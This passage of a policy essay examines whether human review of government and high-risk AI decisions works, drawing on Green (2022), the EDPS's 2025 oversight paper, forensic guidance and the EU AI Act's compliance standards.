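In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) questioned whether reviewers can do what such laws require. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that rely on facial recognition.

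Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. The policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a poor risk score by saying a caseworker will check it, then blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

Green's claim about people's ability does not hold for every kind of review. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who were less accurate than the AI still improved the results when they handled only the cases where the AI's confidence was low. But Green's main proposal does not depend on people always failing. He wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not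 use the algorithm without approval.

This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on someone harmed by a decision. The agency would also have to show that its warnings changed what caseworkers did, which would expose the weakness of a duty of awareness. The main difficulty is that evidence from one office may not hold in another with different cases or a heavier workload, so agencies would need to keep testing after approval.

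### The Supervisor's assumptions and remedies

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve assumptions about oversight as flawed. Several concern the reviewer's mind, such as the belief that automation does not influence human judgment. Others concern the job, where organizations assume that reviewers have the authority, tools and time to intervene, know when they should, and want to protect the people affected.

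In some of the paper's examples, even a reviewer who understood automation bias perfectly would have been unable to review the output properly. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisors could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

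The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which a course on machine error would not address.

The EDPS paper recommends both awareness and procedure, and its training advice goes well beyond warnings. The EDPS advises showing reviewers real examples of the system failing, and cites the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues in support. Reviewers may also need to know which mistakes matter most. In cancer screening, a missed tumor is usually worse than a false alarm, while a bank may lose customers by wrongly blocking their payments. Knowing this helps reviewers choose a sensible threshold, which a general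 warning about over-reliance does not.

The paper's procedures include recording a decision before the system gives its own, and having a second person review important cases. It distinguishes a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision from two reviewers who decide without knowing each other's answers. Article 14(5) would have been clearer if it had made the same distinction.

The paper also suggests "awareness checkpoints," which are prompts or short tasks during the work. Some of these are procedural controls despite the name. For example, airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners need not know about automation bias for this to work.

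For systems that make too many decisions to review, the EDPS considers checking a sample but warns that this often finds harm only after it has happened. Sampling can also miss errors that affect a small group, so the sample should represent different groups and include more of the risky or uncertain cases.

The paper does not rank these measures by strength of evidence. For example, it presents delaying the AI's answer as a way to reduce automation bias, although trials have found mixed effects on final decisions. The paper is still more useful than Article 14 to someone designing a review process, because it describes arrangements an organization could test. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so organizations do not have to adopt any of these measures.

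### Forensic guidance and AI

Forensic guidance has put more emphasis on procedure, as in the Inspector General's recommendations after the Mayfield case and the LSU-E worksheet. The worksheet has examiners judge the candidates from a computer search before they see how the computer ranked them. The AI Act has no general rule about when a reviewer sees the AI's output.

In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Osborne describes a broader approach taken by expert groups that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened. Their reports on fingerprints (2012), handwriting (2021) and DNA (2024) treat forensic work as a system shaped by people, tools, information, procedures, training and management. On this view, an examiner's error is a reason to look at the whole laboratory. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly warns organizations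 not to make the reviewer a scapegoat.

Osborne applies this approach to AI in forensic laboratories and argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough, because a scientist may approve output without understanding it, or a polished summary may sway a reviewer. Osborne wants reviewers to have the ability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool. Osborne also wants laboratories to ask, before buying a tool, how well it has performed in testing and what will happen when a scientist disagrees with it. The paper recommends a 2025 framework by Stacey and colleagues that helps laboratories document the risks and safeguards of proposed AI projects.

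One of Osborne's tests for meaningful review is whether people can describe how the tool influenced their thinking. This is hard to do, because introspection reveals little about such influences. A laboratory would get better evidence by having the reviewer record an opinion before reading an AI's summary. Osborne's article does not propose that, but it does call for documentation, competency assessment and audits.

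### Where a training record is enough

Organizations can probably meet much of Article 4 by keeping a record of suitable courses, because it requires measures and not results. Records could also show that two people confirmed a biometric match, but not how many false matches such pairs let through. It is less settled what a provider must show about awareness of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective human oversight.

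Technical standards could settle the question. The EU plans "harmonised standards" that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, but these are behind schedule. The Commission is also supposed to publish guidelines on the high-risk duties. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the "gold standard", but expect regulators to find it too expensive. A cheaper option would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified. With a checklist, a regulator could confirm that a hospital uses a promising procedure, but not that the procedure works there.

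The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well reviewers detect and correct errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm matters most, but serious harm may be too rare for a single hospital to measure, so regulators would probably also need error rates.

If regulators set a required rate for catching wrong outputs, they would also need to ask how often reviewers reject correct ones. Otherwise, reviewers could meet any target by rejecting everything, and the rule would reward the warned reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example, who made more mistakes overall. Regulators would need to require both rates to be measured on a realistic mix of cases, and compare the final decisions with those the AI would have made alone.
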